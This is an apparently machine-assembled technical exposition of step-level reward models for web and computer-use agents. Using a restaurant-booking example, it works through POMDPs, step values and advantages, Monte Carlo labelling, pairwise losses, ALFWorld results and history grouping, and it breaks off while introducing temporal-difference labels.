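# Step-level reward models for web, software and computer-use agents in stochastic environments

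## What a step reward model scores, and why agent tasks make it hard

A step reward model is trained to score the individual actions of an AI agent. Given the task, everything that has happened so far, and one action the agent has taken or proposes to take, it returns a number for how good that action is. Much of the literature calls it a process reward model, or PRM. The agent is a language model that acts in an external environment such as a website, a code base or a computer desktop. Developers use the scores to choose among proposed actions while the agent works, to guide a search through possible continuations, and to train the agent.

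### The agent loop and the state behind the page

An agent receives an instruction, such as to book a table for two on Friday at seven, and an observation, which on the web is a screenshot or a text version of the page. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a click, a typed string or a command. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. Each turn of this loop is a step, and the loop continues until the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. The agent in *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) made restaurant reservations on a real booking site. It could also ask the user questions, and the answers counted as observations.

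Most such tasks are scored only at the end, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a twenty-step run fails, the 0 doesn't show which step was at fault, and a successful run may contain bad steps that later ones repaired. Step scores are meant to show how good each step was.

The usual formal description of the loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it into AI planning from operations research. Their running case was a robot in an office building, which sometimes overshoots when it turns and cannot always tell one corridor from another. A POMDP has these parts:

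- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the environment, including whatever no screen displays;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward, which in agent tasks is usually the 1 or 0 at the end;
- an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of seeing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

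Partial observability means that the agent receives the observation $o$ but never the state $s$. On a booking site, $s$ includes the restaurant's reservation database and whatever other visitors are doing at that moment, while $o$ is the page. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) treats the environment as partially observable too, for agents that analyse data by writing programs. The state consists of the files and the interpreter, and the agent knows that state only through the interpreter's output.

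An agent that cannot see the state should not choose its actions from the latest observation alone. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, it would then act identically in every place that looks the same. They have the agent keep a belief state $b(s)$, a probability for each state the world might be in, and update it after every action and observation. One of their examples has four squares in a row. The third from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. An agent that starts with equal belief in the three plain squares, moves east and does not see the goal should now put only 0.10 on the westernmost square and 0.45 on each of the other two, although the view has not changed. Once the agent has the belief state, no further detail about earlier actions and observations would improve its estimate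 of where it is.

Computing $b$ requires $T$ and $O$, and for a live website the agent has neither. Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, a planning system for web tasks, describe the transition function as something the website induces and the agent does not know. Language-model agents therefore keep the raw material from which a belief could be computed, which is the history. *AMBER* (2026) writes it as the full sequence of observations and actions. With the instruction $x$ added, that is

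$$h_t = (x,\; o_0, a_0,\; \dots,\; o_{t-1}, a_{t-1},\; o_t).$$

The agent chooses actions using a policy, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$, which gives each possible action a probability based on the history. The agent uses the history in place of the state, which it can't see. Full histories of web pages soon grow too long for a model to process, so many agents shorten them. *TimeWarp* (2026), for example, keeps the latest page and the agent's earlier responses.

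### Scores for whole runs and scores for steps

An outcome reward model takes $x$ and a finished run $\tau$ and predicts the run's final grade $r(\tau)$, which is 1 or 0. Its training data are runs from the policy's attempts at many tasks, each labeled with its grade.

A step reward model reads $h_t$ and $a_t$, and it is less obvious what its number ought to mean. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, and Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, both take the answer from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards. The score should be the step value, the expected final grade if the agent takes this action now and then carries on with its usual policy:

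$$Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau) \mid h_t, a_t, \text{ then } \pi \,\right].$$

With grades of 1 and 0 this is a probability of success. Choudhury's version also contains a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less; Putta and colleagues set it to 1, and it then drops out. Two more quantities follow from $Q$. The state value is the average over the actions that the policy might choose at this point, and the advantage is the amount by which one action beats that average:

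$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h_t)\, Q^{\pi}(h_t, a), \qquad \mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t).$$

The advantage separates the quality of an action from the difficulty of the situation. An action with a step value of 0.90 is poor if the agent's average choice at that point has a 0.95 chance of success, while a step value of 0.30 is excellent if the average is 0.10.

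The superscript $\pi$ means that $Q$ depends on the agent as well as the site. A click that opens a fiddly calendar is worth more to an agent that handles calendars well than to one that struggles with them. Replacing the agent or training it further therefore changes the correct scores, even if every page stays the same.

The simplest use of any reward model is Best-of-N: sample $N$ candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Xi and colleagues apply it to whole runs. The agent completes the task $N$ times and the reward model picks a winner. Choudhury applies it at every turn:

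$$a_t = \arg\max_{i \le N} Q^{\pi}\big(h_t, a_t^{(i)}\big), \qquad a_t^{(1)}, \dots, a_t^{(N)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

A rejected solution to a mathematics problem wastes only computing time, but eight complete runs on a booking site may leave eight reservations. With selection at each turn, the agent executes only the chosen action. The choice is the same whether the model predicts $Q$ or the advantage, because all candidates share the same history and therefore the same $V$.

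### A booking with two possible first moves

Suppose the agent has reached the restaurant's page, and its policy proposes two actions. Action A requests the exact slot, Friday at seven. With probability 0.6 the slot is free, and the agent then completes the booking with probability 0.9. Otherwise the site refuses the request, and from the refusal page the agent still manages to satisfy the user with probability 0.3. So

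$$Q(A) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

Action B opens the calendar first. This takes extra clicks, any of which could go wrong, but the agent sees its options before it commits. Let $Q(B) = 0.70$, and suppose for simplicity that the calendar page is equally promising every time. If the policy chooses A and B equally often, the state value is 0.68, the advantage of A is −0.02 and that of B is +0.02.

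B is the better action, even though in 60% of runs A leads to a page from which the agent succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.70 from the calendar page. Someone who watched one run of each action and preferred whichever reached the better page would choose A six times out of ten. Collecting more of these votes would only make the majority for A more certain. But compared with B, A gains 0.20 in six runs out of ten and loses 0.40 in the other four. Averaged over all runs, that is a gain of 0.12 and a loss of 0.16, so A is worse by 0.04. An accurate step reward model therefore scores B higher, and it will look wrong in most checks against a single run of A.

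Opening a calendar can be valuable in a POMDP even though it doesn't directly advance the booking. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Every action can do some of both, and its expected value includes both effects. Looking first is worthwhile when what the agent learns improves its expected outcome by more than the act of looking reduces it.

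### Why a line of a proof is easier to score

Step scoring began with school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each model-written solution, and trained a reward model to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems, and found that a reward model trained on such labels picked correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) still describes research on these models as concentrated on formal reasoning, where steps can be checked by logic.

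Take a line from one of Lightman and colleagues' own examples, which goes from $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ to $5x = 2(3x-7)$. The line is right. It is right whoever wrote it, and it stays right if the next line contains a blunder. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) turns the intuition into a definition: a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. The ideal score is then

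$$r(h_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some correct solution begins with } h_t, a_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This definition stops being useful when applied to the booking site, with successful runs in place of correct solutions. Actions A and B both score 1 because either can end in a booking. A click on the restaurant's photo gallery also scores 1, because the agent can press the back button and carry on. Xi and colleagues use the back button example to argue that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. They also describe the opposite problem, in which an agent that wants to comment on a page must first leave it to log in. A judge who asks only whether the agent is nearer to the target page would see this necessary step as a mistake.

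In mathematics, Uesato and colleagues count a step as a major mistake if the writer would have to undo it to reach the correct solution, even if nothing it states is false. On the web, undoing a step is often easy but sometimes impossible. Putta and colleagues note that live sites do not always let an agent roll back an action, and they name bank transfers among the settings where errors are risky. The same careless click may add two steps on a search page but make the whole task fail on a payment page. Unlike a label of "correct", a step value reflects this difference through the runs that follow.

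The other difference lies in what happens after the step. In written reasoning the new state is the old text with the new step attached, as *Attention as a Compass* (2025) states explicitly, so nothing outside the text can intervene. The value of a step is then identical to the value of the text that results from it, and *GenPRM* (2025) duly writes the two as equal when it estimates them. For an agent the equality holds only on average over the pages that might come back:

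$$Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) = \sum_{o'} \Pr(o' \mid h_t, a_t)\; V^{\pi}(h_t, a_t, o').$$

In the booking example, the left side is 0.66 for action A, while the pages on the right side are worth 0.9 and 0.3, so no run of A reaches a page worth 0.66. Choudhury concludes that methods that search ahead through possible reasoning steps rely on known, deterministic transitions, but an agent in an external environment cannot list its future states in advance.

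The contrast between mathematics and agent tasks is less sharp than this suggests. Lightman and colleagues needed a third label, neutral, for steps that were technically valid but misleading or poorly chosen. Steps in mathematics can also be scored by their predicted outcome. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will be correct, and warns that a common way of producing labels mixes the two. Agents do make plain errors, such as typing the wrong date into a form, but the harm depends on the rest of the run. A wrong date does little harm if the agent notices it before submitting the form. For most agent actions, the predicted outcome is the only one of the two scores that separates good from bad.

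### Hidden facts and random change

The 0.4 chance that the site refuses action A can come from a hidden fact or from random change. In the first case, another guest may have booked the table yesterday, and the booking is in the database but not shown on the page. Putta and colleagues give such hidden facts as a reason to model web tasks as POMDPs, because the agent does not know what is available until it tries to book. In the second case, the table is free when the page loads, but another guest may take it while the agent is working, which makes the transition stochastic. A language model needs a while to read a page and write its answer, which leaves time for this to happen. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the page stays live during that interval, so the agent applies its action to a page that may no longer match the one it read. Lobo and colleagues also call web tasks inherently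 stochastic, with content that can change unpredictably or in response to the agent.

In the formalism a hidden fact belongs to the belief $b(s)$ and random change belongs to the transition function $T$. The probability of the next observation multiplies the two together and adds up the results:

$$\Pr(o' \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, O(o' \mid s', a_t).$$

Very different worlds can therefore produce the same forecast. Here are three that fit the booking example:

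| Source of the uncertainty | Table free when the page loads | Free table stays free until the request | Request succeeds | Q(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact only | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Random change only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The agent's history before the request can be the same in all three rows. In each row the agent faces six acceptances for every four refusals, and nothing it has seen distinguishes one row from another. A step reward model that reads only the history cannot distinguish them either. This does not matter for scoring action A, because 0.66 is the correct score in every row.

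It can matter for action B, whose value the example fixed at 0.70. If somebody booked the table yesterday, opening the calendar reveals this, and the agent can choose another time before it makes a request. Opening the calendar doesn't stop a rival who is about to book, and the extra clicks give that rival more time. Opening a real calendar would therefore tend to be worth more in the first row than in the second. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes a remedy for the second row, which is to check for relevant changes immediately before the action goes through. This shortens the time in which a rival can get in first.

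Papers differ on whether to model state transitions as random. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) draws the next state from a probability distribution, as Putta and colleagues do. *Read More, Think More* (2026), also about web agents, treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state and the action. If the state is rich enough, the choice is partly a matter of convention, since including the other guests and their intentions in $s$ turns apparent chance into hidden information. This does not work when the state is only the interaction history, which is how Xi and colleagues define it while assuming that it changes deterministically. The next history includes the next page, and on a live booking site the past and the chosen action do not determine that page. Their experiments used simulated settings (an online shop and two games), where the assumption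 is much easier to defend.

Someone who can restore the site to exactly the same state and repeat action A can tell the two origins apart. With random change alone, the average success will approach 0.66 as the repetitions increase. With a hidden fact, the table's availability is the same in every repetition, so the average will approach 0.9 if the table was free and 0.3 if it was not. Repetitions from that one saved state therefore cannot measure 0.66, the correct score for an agent that cannot see the database. Measuring it requires repetitions across many bookings that look alike to the agent but differ in whether the table is free.

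## Estimating the value of a step from repeated runs

The step value $Q$ is an average over everything that could follow an action. The most direct way to estimate it is to let the agent finish the task many times after taking that action, and count the successes. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation. If $n$ rollouts pass through the action (a rollout is one run to the end of the task), and rollout $i$ ends with the grade $r(\tau^{(i)})$, the estimate is

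$$\hat{Q}(h_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\tau^{(i)}).$$

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) applies the method to written reasoning and calls it unbiased, meaning that a single estimate may be far off but the errors average out to zero. *QLASS* (2025) lists *Math-Shepherd* (2023) as an early system that used random rollouts instead of human labels for reasoning steps.

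Developers can get several rollouts through the same action in two ways. The first is to start fresh runs from a chosen point in the task. *AgentRM* (2025) does this in three simulated environments, including the online shop WebShop and the household text game ALFWorld, and averages the outcomes at each new point of a search tree. The second, which Choudhury used, is to run whole tasks repeatedly and pool the runs that happen to pass through the same action after the same history.

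### Choudhury's AgentPRM, stage by stage

Choudhury calls the method AgentPRM, a name Xi and colleagues later gave to a different method. Choudhury's method repeats three stages, training the reward model and the agent in turn.

In the first stage the current policy, $\pi_{i-1}$, plays the training tasks in many copies of the environment at once. The language model receives a batch of histories and returns a batch of actions. Each task comes up several times, so that some histories recur. The program stores the runs in a lookup table, under a key that it computes (hashes) from the history and the action. Two runs share an entry only if both parts match exactly. The training target for an entry is the average of what its runs went on to earn:

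$$\hat{Q}(h, a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(h,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(h,a)} \; \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k .$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(h,a)$ is the set of runs in the entry and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a single grade at the end and no discount, the target is the share of these runs that succeeded. Choudhury found this method much simpler than Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and has to coordinate its runs, whereas independent runs can finish in any order.

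The second stage trains the reward model $Q_\phi$ to predict the targets, with a soft binary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q} \log Q_\phi(h,a) + (1-\hat{Q}) \log\big(1 - Q_\phi(h,a)\big)\right].$$

"Soft" means that the label can be any number from 0 to 1. For a label of 0.66, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.66. The same prediction minimizes the loss if the model instead receives the same input 100 times, 66 times with the label 1 and 34 times with the label 0. Training can therefore average over runs even where the table holds only one run per entry, as long as the model makes similar predictions for similar inputs.

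The third stage updates the agent:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\phi(h,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The exact solution multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{Q_\phi/\beta}$ and rescales. In the booking example, requesting the slot (A) has a value of 0.66 and opening the calendar (B) has a value of 0.70. A policy that started at fifty-fifty would choose B 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.01$. If the reward model swapped the two scores, the policy would move just as far towards A.

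Choudhury approximates this solution with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). The policy generates two responses to a stored history, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the preferred response more likely. This stage requires no interaction with the environment because it reuses histories from the first stage. The update keeps the policy close to $\pi_{i-1}$ rather than to the original agent, because the reward model was trained on runs of $\pi_{i-1}$ and its scores become less reliable as the agent moves away from those runs.

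Then the new policy plays the tasks and the cycle starts again. Fresh runs are necessary because the correct scores change with the agent.

### Results on ALFWorld

In ALFWorld, the agent does chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet by typing commands like "go to shelf 1". Choudhury started both the agent and the reward model from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, and first fine-tuned the agent on example runs. The test used 134 games that differed from the training games and allowed at most 30 actions in each.

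| Policy | Success alone (%) | Success with Best-of-16 (%) | Mean number of actions, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($\pi_0$) | 64.9 | 67.9 | 14.9 |
| Iteration 1 ($\pi_1$) | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14.0 |
| Iteration 2 ($\pi_2$) | 85.8 | 88.8 | 12.6 |
| Iteration 3 ($\pi_3$) | 88.1 | 91.0 | 12.7 |

Best-of-16 here means choosing among 16 responses at every turn. The first two rows used the same reward model, trained on the runs of $\pi_0$. It added 3 points to $\pi_0$ and more than 10 to the next policy. A likely reason is that the next policy produced better candidates.

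The rise from 64.9% to 88.1% is large, but the final gain from Best-of-16, from 88.1% to 91.0%, is less certain. It is a difference of four successes in 134 games (118 versus 122), and the standard error of a success rate near 88% on that many games is almost 3 points.

Larger models of the time did worse with prompting alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76.1% and GPT-4o 65.7%, but unlike the 3B model, neither had trained on the game. Others have since passed these results. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 95% on unseen ALFWorld tasks for 7B agents trained by reinforcement learning without a separate reward model, although these agents could take up to 50 actions.

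It isn't clear how many rollouts the 3B results required. Choudhury reports 10,000 per iteration when describing the experiment, but a later comparison lists the same success rates for training with 70,000. Spread evenly over the 3,257 training games, 10,000 rollouts would be about three per game, and 70,000 would be about 21.

### Absolute scores and pairwise scores

The reward model learns to predict an absolute score, but online DPO uses it to rank two responses and Best-of-N uses it to rank sixteen. Choudhury therefore also trained a version on comparisons, expecting that judging an action against its alternatives would be easier than scoring it on a scale that must hold for every situation.

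For this version, the table lists all the actions that the agent tried after a given history, with their estimated values. Two actions form a preference pair if their estimates differ by at least a margin $\delta$. The model then learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard loss for paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(Q_\phi(h,a_1) - Q_\phi(h,a_2)\big)\right],$$

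where $a_1$ is the better action of the pair and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. With 70,000 rollouts, the agents trained on the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well. Choudhury calls this surprising and suggests that the amount of data explains it. A history that occurs only once offers nothing to compare, so the pairwise version discards it. Far fewer histories occur more than once, and whatever pairwise training gains by posing an easier question, it may lose through having fewer examples.

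The booking example suggests another reason for the similar results. Suppose each preference pair comes from comparing one rollout of A with one of B. The margin does not filter out noise here, because the two grades are either equal or differ by a full point. B wins in 0.70 × 0.34 = 23.8% of comparisons and A wins in 0.66 × 0.30 = 19.8%. The rest are ties, which produce no preference pair. So 45% of the preference pairs rank the two actions in the wrong order. But B still wins more often, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by ln(0.238/0.198) = 0.184. This equals the difference between the log-odds of 0.70 and 0.66, so with unlimited data the absolute loss would lead to the same ranking and the same gap in log-odds.

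This works only because the comparison uses final outcomes and not the pages that A and B lead to.

### How many runs a label needs

One rollout of action A gives 1 with probability 0.66 and 0 otherwise. Neither label is close to the true value, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34} = 0.47$. Averaging $n$ rollouts divides this by $\sqrt{n}$, and the standard error of the difference between A and B, with $n$ rollouts each, is

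$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{n}} = \frac{0.66}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The true difference of 0.04 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 1,100, so comparing these two actions at this one point in the task would take about 2,200 rollouts.

Larger differences take far fewer rollouts to detect. By the same standard, telling 0.40 from 0.60 takes 48 rollouts per action, and telling 0.30 from 0.70 takes 11. A few dozen rollouts can therefore reveal a serious mistake, but they are little help in choosing between two sensible actions.

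The same noise affects thresholds. *ATLaS* (2025) averages rollouts from each step of an agent's run and marks a step as critical if the value changes by more than 0.1. Suppose a step leaves the true value at 0.5, and each estimate uses ten rollouts graded 1 or 0. By chance alone, the estimated value would rise by more than 0.1 in a quarter of cases and fall by more than 0.1 in another quarter.

A learned reward model can combine evidence from many restaurants whose pages look alike, so it does not need 1,100 rollouts for every entry in the table. As with the hundred labels above, the errors in single labels tend to cancel. But the labels within a run are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same outcome. Ten thousand rollouts of about 15 actions each yield 150,000 labelled steps but only 10,000 outcomes. If the agent opens the right cabinet and then abandons the task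 for an unrelated reason, every good step in that run is labelled a failure.

In an experiment with 10,000 rollouts, Choudhury saw the agent's success rate fall from 64% to 32% before it recovered, and attributed the fall to this noise in the reward model. Adding scores from a reference policy made training more stable.

#### Repeating one task or sampling many

It also matters how the rollouts are distributed over tasks. Take the version of the booking example in which all refusals come from a hidden fact, so that repeats of a single booking cannot measure the value of A. If $k$ different bookings each receive $m$ rollouts, the variance of the estimate for A is

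$$\frac{1}{k}\left(0.0864 + \frac{0.138}{m}\right).$$

The first number is the variance between free and taken tables, and the second is the variance between runs on the same table. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.015 for 1,000 bookings run once each, 0.032 for 100 bookings run ten times each, and 0.094 for ten bookings run 100 times each. Adding bookings therefore improves the estimate of $Q$ more than adding repeats, but repeats are still necessary for the lookup table to average over more than one run and for the pairwise loss to have any pairs.

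Starting the rollouts after the action can introduce another error. In the Monte Carlo method that Xi and colleagues describe as common practice, the extra runs begin from the state after the action, and *AgentRM* also averages runs from the new state. This causes no error if the environment always responds to the action in the same way. On the booking site, though, the response varies, and the site has already responded when the runs begin. They will average about 0.9 or about 0.3, depending on the page, instead of A's true value of 0.66. A correct estimate has to include the chance that the site refuses the action, either by repeating the action in each rollout or by averaging over many runs in which the agent took it.

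### Labelling a step good if any rollout succeeds

Many reward models for reasoning use a cruder label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes soft estimation, which is the average used so far, from hard estimation, which gives a step the label 1 if at least one of $K$ sampled continuations reaches the correct answer:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k \le K} r(\tau^{(k)}).$$

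Xi and colleagues write the same rule for agents, as the conventional method that they compare with their own, which learns instead from changes in predicted success between steps. Their text defines $Q$ as the expected success, yet the rule doesn't estimate that quantity. An action with success probability $q$ receives the label 1 with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^K .$$

| True step value | Labelled good with 1 rollout | With 4 rollouts | With 16 rollouts | With 64 rollouts |
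|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 0.66 (action A) | 66% | 98.7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.70 (action B) | 70% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 16 rollouts, the any-success rule labels an action "good" more often than not even if the action fails 19 times out of 20. A and B almost always get the same label, so training on these labels gives a model almost no signal to prefer B. More rollouts would make an average more accurate, but they make the any-success rule worse because they move the expected label of every action that can succeed closer to 1.

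Smaller values of $K$ keep some of the information but use rollouts inefficiently. With four rollouts per label, the expected labels for A and B differ by about 0.005 instead of 0.04. Separating them at two standard errors would take about 12,000 rollouts per action, eleven times as many as plain averaging.

The rule is better justified in mathematics. After a valid step, a weak model may still fail to finish the solution in 19 of 20 runs. The one success shows that a correct solution can contain the step, which is what a correctness label should record. Averaging the runs would lower the step's score because of the model's later mistakes. For an agent on a booking site, the one success may have come from a table that happened to be free or a lucky click, so the score should also reflect the 19 failures. Ignoring them is especially harmful if a failure can leave behind a wrong payment.

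### Why long histories rarely repeat

Averaging requires more than one rollout in the same table entry. Choudhury's key contains the whole history, so a single different click earlier in the run puts two otherwise identical steps in different entries. Choudhury's definition counts the agent's written reasoning as part of the action, and if the key also includes that reasoning, a difference in wording separates the steps too.

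If two runs of the same task choose the same action and get the same observation with probability 0.8 at each turn, they still agree after five turns in 33% of cases and after fifteen turns in 3.5%. If the site also changes, so that the same action leads to the same page only half the time, the probability per turn drops to 0.4 and the runs agree after five turns in 1% of cases. Most late steps then have a history that no other run shares, so their average is taken over a single outcome, 0 or 1.

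He and colleagues measured how quickly matches disappear as more earlier states are compared. They trained agents with eight runs per task and counted the steps whose current state and a given number of earlier states matched those of another step. With one earlier state, 77% of steps in ALFWorld and 59% in WebShop had a match. With four, 19% and 9% did. This test is more lenient than matching the whole history because it compares only states and goes back at most four turns.

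A common response is to drop the history from the key. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) takes eight runs of one task, groups all visits to the same current state, and compares the rewards that followed each action there. This grouping needs no extra runs, whereas starting new rollouts from every state would take too much computation, according to the paper. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states occurred more than once. The share of steps that can be compared is even higher, since a state with fifty visits contributes fifty steps. *GAGPO* (2026) found that only 5 to 7% of steps under this method had no other step to compare with. *PGPO* (2026) still matches on the current observation alone in its main experiments, although its agent receives part of the history in its prompt.

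When the page alone is the key, the average mixes different situations. On the booking site, the restaurant's page may look the same on the agent's first visit as it does after the site has refused a request for Friday at seven. Requesting that slot is worth 0.66 on the first visit but almost nothing after a refusal, unless somebody cancels. Averaging the two visits together gives a value that is wrong for both. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in text games, where an agent in front of a locked blue chest needs to know whether it has already come across a blue key, and the description of the room may not include that.

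He et al. found that mixing steps with different histories clearly biased the advantages, compared with those from groups that shared both state and history. But training only on steps with matching histories failed, because there were few such steps and their groups were small and noisy. Their compromise computes an advantage at every level of matching, from the current state alone to the current state plus four earlier ones, and takes a weighted sum. By default the weights rise in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, so the strictest comparison counts most. For a 1.5B agent in WebShop, this raised success from 73.2% to 78.1%. For a 7B agent the gain was 1.5 points, not much more than the spread across the random seeds used in testing.

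Both environments are favourable cases because their text repeats exactly. *GAGPO* acknowledges a limitation where observations are random or reveal only part of the state. Exact matches become rare, so the groups shrink towards one step and the method falls back towards an estimate from a single run. The paper suggests grouping states that are similar instead of identical. That would make the groups larger, but someone would have to decide which differences between pages to ignore, such as a changed advertisement, and which to keep, such as a changed price that may determine the outcome of the task.

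### How random ALFWorld is

Choudhury argues for learning step values because agents face unknown, stochastic transitions, but tests the method in ALFWorld, which has little randomness of that kind. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built ALFWorld's text version on TextWorld, whose transitions Côté and colleagues (2018) described as deterministic. According to Shridhar and colleagues, a fixed set of rules governs each game. Opening a closed microwave, for example, always replaces the fact "closed" with the fact "open". The engine can draw its sentences from several templates, so the wording of an observation might in principle vary, but *GAGPO* describes the observations as deterministic and relies on exact text matches.

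In ALFWorld, the agent sees only what is at its current location and must open drawers and cabinets to find the object it needs. The test also includes unfamiliar rooms. It resembles a version of the booking example in which some tables are already taken but no other guests can take one in the meantime. ALFWorld is therefore a weak test of how the method copes when the same action in the same state leads to different results.

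Within a single ALFWorld game, rollouts differ almost entirely because the agent samples its actions. If the agent always chose its most probable action, a single rollout would give the exact value of a step in that game. On a live site, the environment would also vary, so the same number of rollouts would give noisier labels.

The mug also starts in the same drawer in every repeated rollout of one game. The average of those rollouts therefore estimates the value of opening drawer 3 in that house, which depends on whether the mug is there. An agent that doesn't know where the mug is needs the average over many houses. The reward model can learn that average only from a variety of games, so the 3,257 training games probably helped it more here than the repeated rollouts did.

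### Step values on live and randomised sites

The rollout-based step values discussed so far all come from simulated environments. Running the booking comparison on a live site would send more than two thousand requests to real restaurants, and some would end in real reservations. Work from 2026 on web and computer-use agents uses other methods to score steps.

*OpAgent* (2026) trains on both live sites and a self-hosted set. A separate judge scores the whole run, while a rule-based decision tree scores each step by checking whether it worked as intended. An action can pass this check and still lower the chance of success later. *PRO-CUA* (2026) collects situations from the agent's own runs and samples several new actions for each, but carries none of them out, to avoid extra browser interactions. A model grades the actions from the screenshot and the list of earlier actions.

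*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) removes the chance events instead. Its benchmark, WebStep, consists of ten self-hosted sites modelled on real ones, each with a deterministic program behind its pages. This lets researchers follow an agent's progress step by step, but it also leaves out the rival guest. Developers could bring the guest back on self-hosted sites by making requests fail at a chosen rate, such as 0.4, varying which tables are already taken, and resetting the site after every run. They could then run each action thousands of times without affecting any real restaurant, and check whether a reward model trained on far fewer runs ranks B above A.

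## Learning from the change in predicted success between steps

A reward model that already predicts success fairly well can supply labels for its own further training. If its prediction rises from 0.5 at one step to 0.8 at the next, the rise is evidence about what happened in between, and observing it takes no extra rollouts. Methods that learn from such differences go by the name of temporal-difference (TD) learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard update for the value of a state $s$ under a fixed policy:

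$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

Here $s'$ is one next state drawn from the transition probabilities, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The term in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the current estimate and an estimate from one step later. A single draw of $s'$ may be unusually good or bad, but many small updates average this out.

The AgentPRM that Xi and colleagues published in November 2025 adapts the idea to language-model agents. It compares the score of an action with the score of the previous action, whereas the standard update compares the value of one state with the value of the next. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but it does in a stochastic one such as a booking site.

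### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues want a step score to reflect both "promise", their term for the step value $Q$, and "progress", their term for the advantage. They argue that a model trained on promise alone leads a search to exploit what already looks good and explore too little.

This argument has less theoretical support than the example of logging in before commenting suggests. A correct $Q$ already includes the benefit of logging in, because it counts everything that follows. $Q$ and the advantage also rank the candidate actions identically at any given point in the task. If a separate progress term helps, it must be by helping the model learn better from limited data.

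Write $M_t$ for the model's score of the action at step $t$, and $\hat{Q}_t$ for the label. The loss has two parts, which the training algorithm adds together:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big)^2\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_A .$$

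The first part fits the score, and the second fits the change in score since the previous step. Xi and colleagues set $\beta = 1$.

### How the labels arise

For the labels, the agent plays each training task 16 times and the current reward model scores every step. The training program then computes a TD residual for each step, which is the change in predicted success plus any reward received:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}.$$

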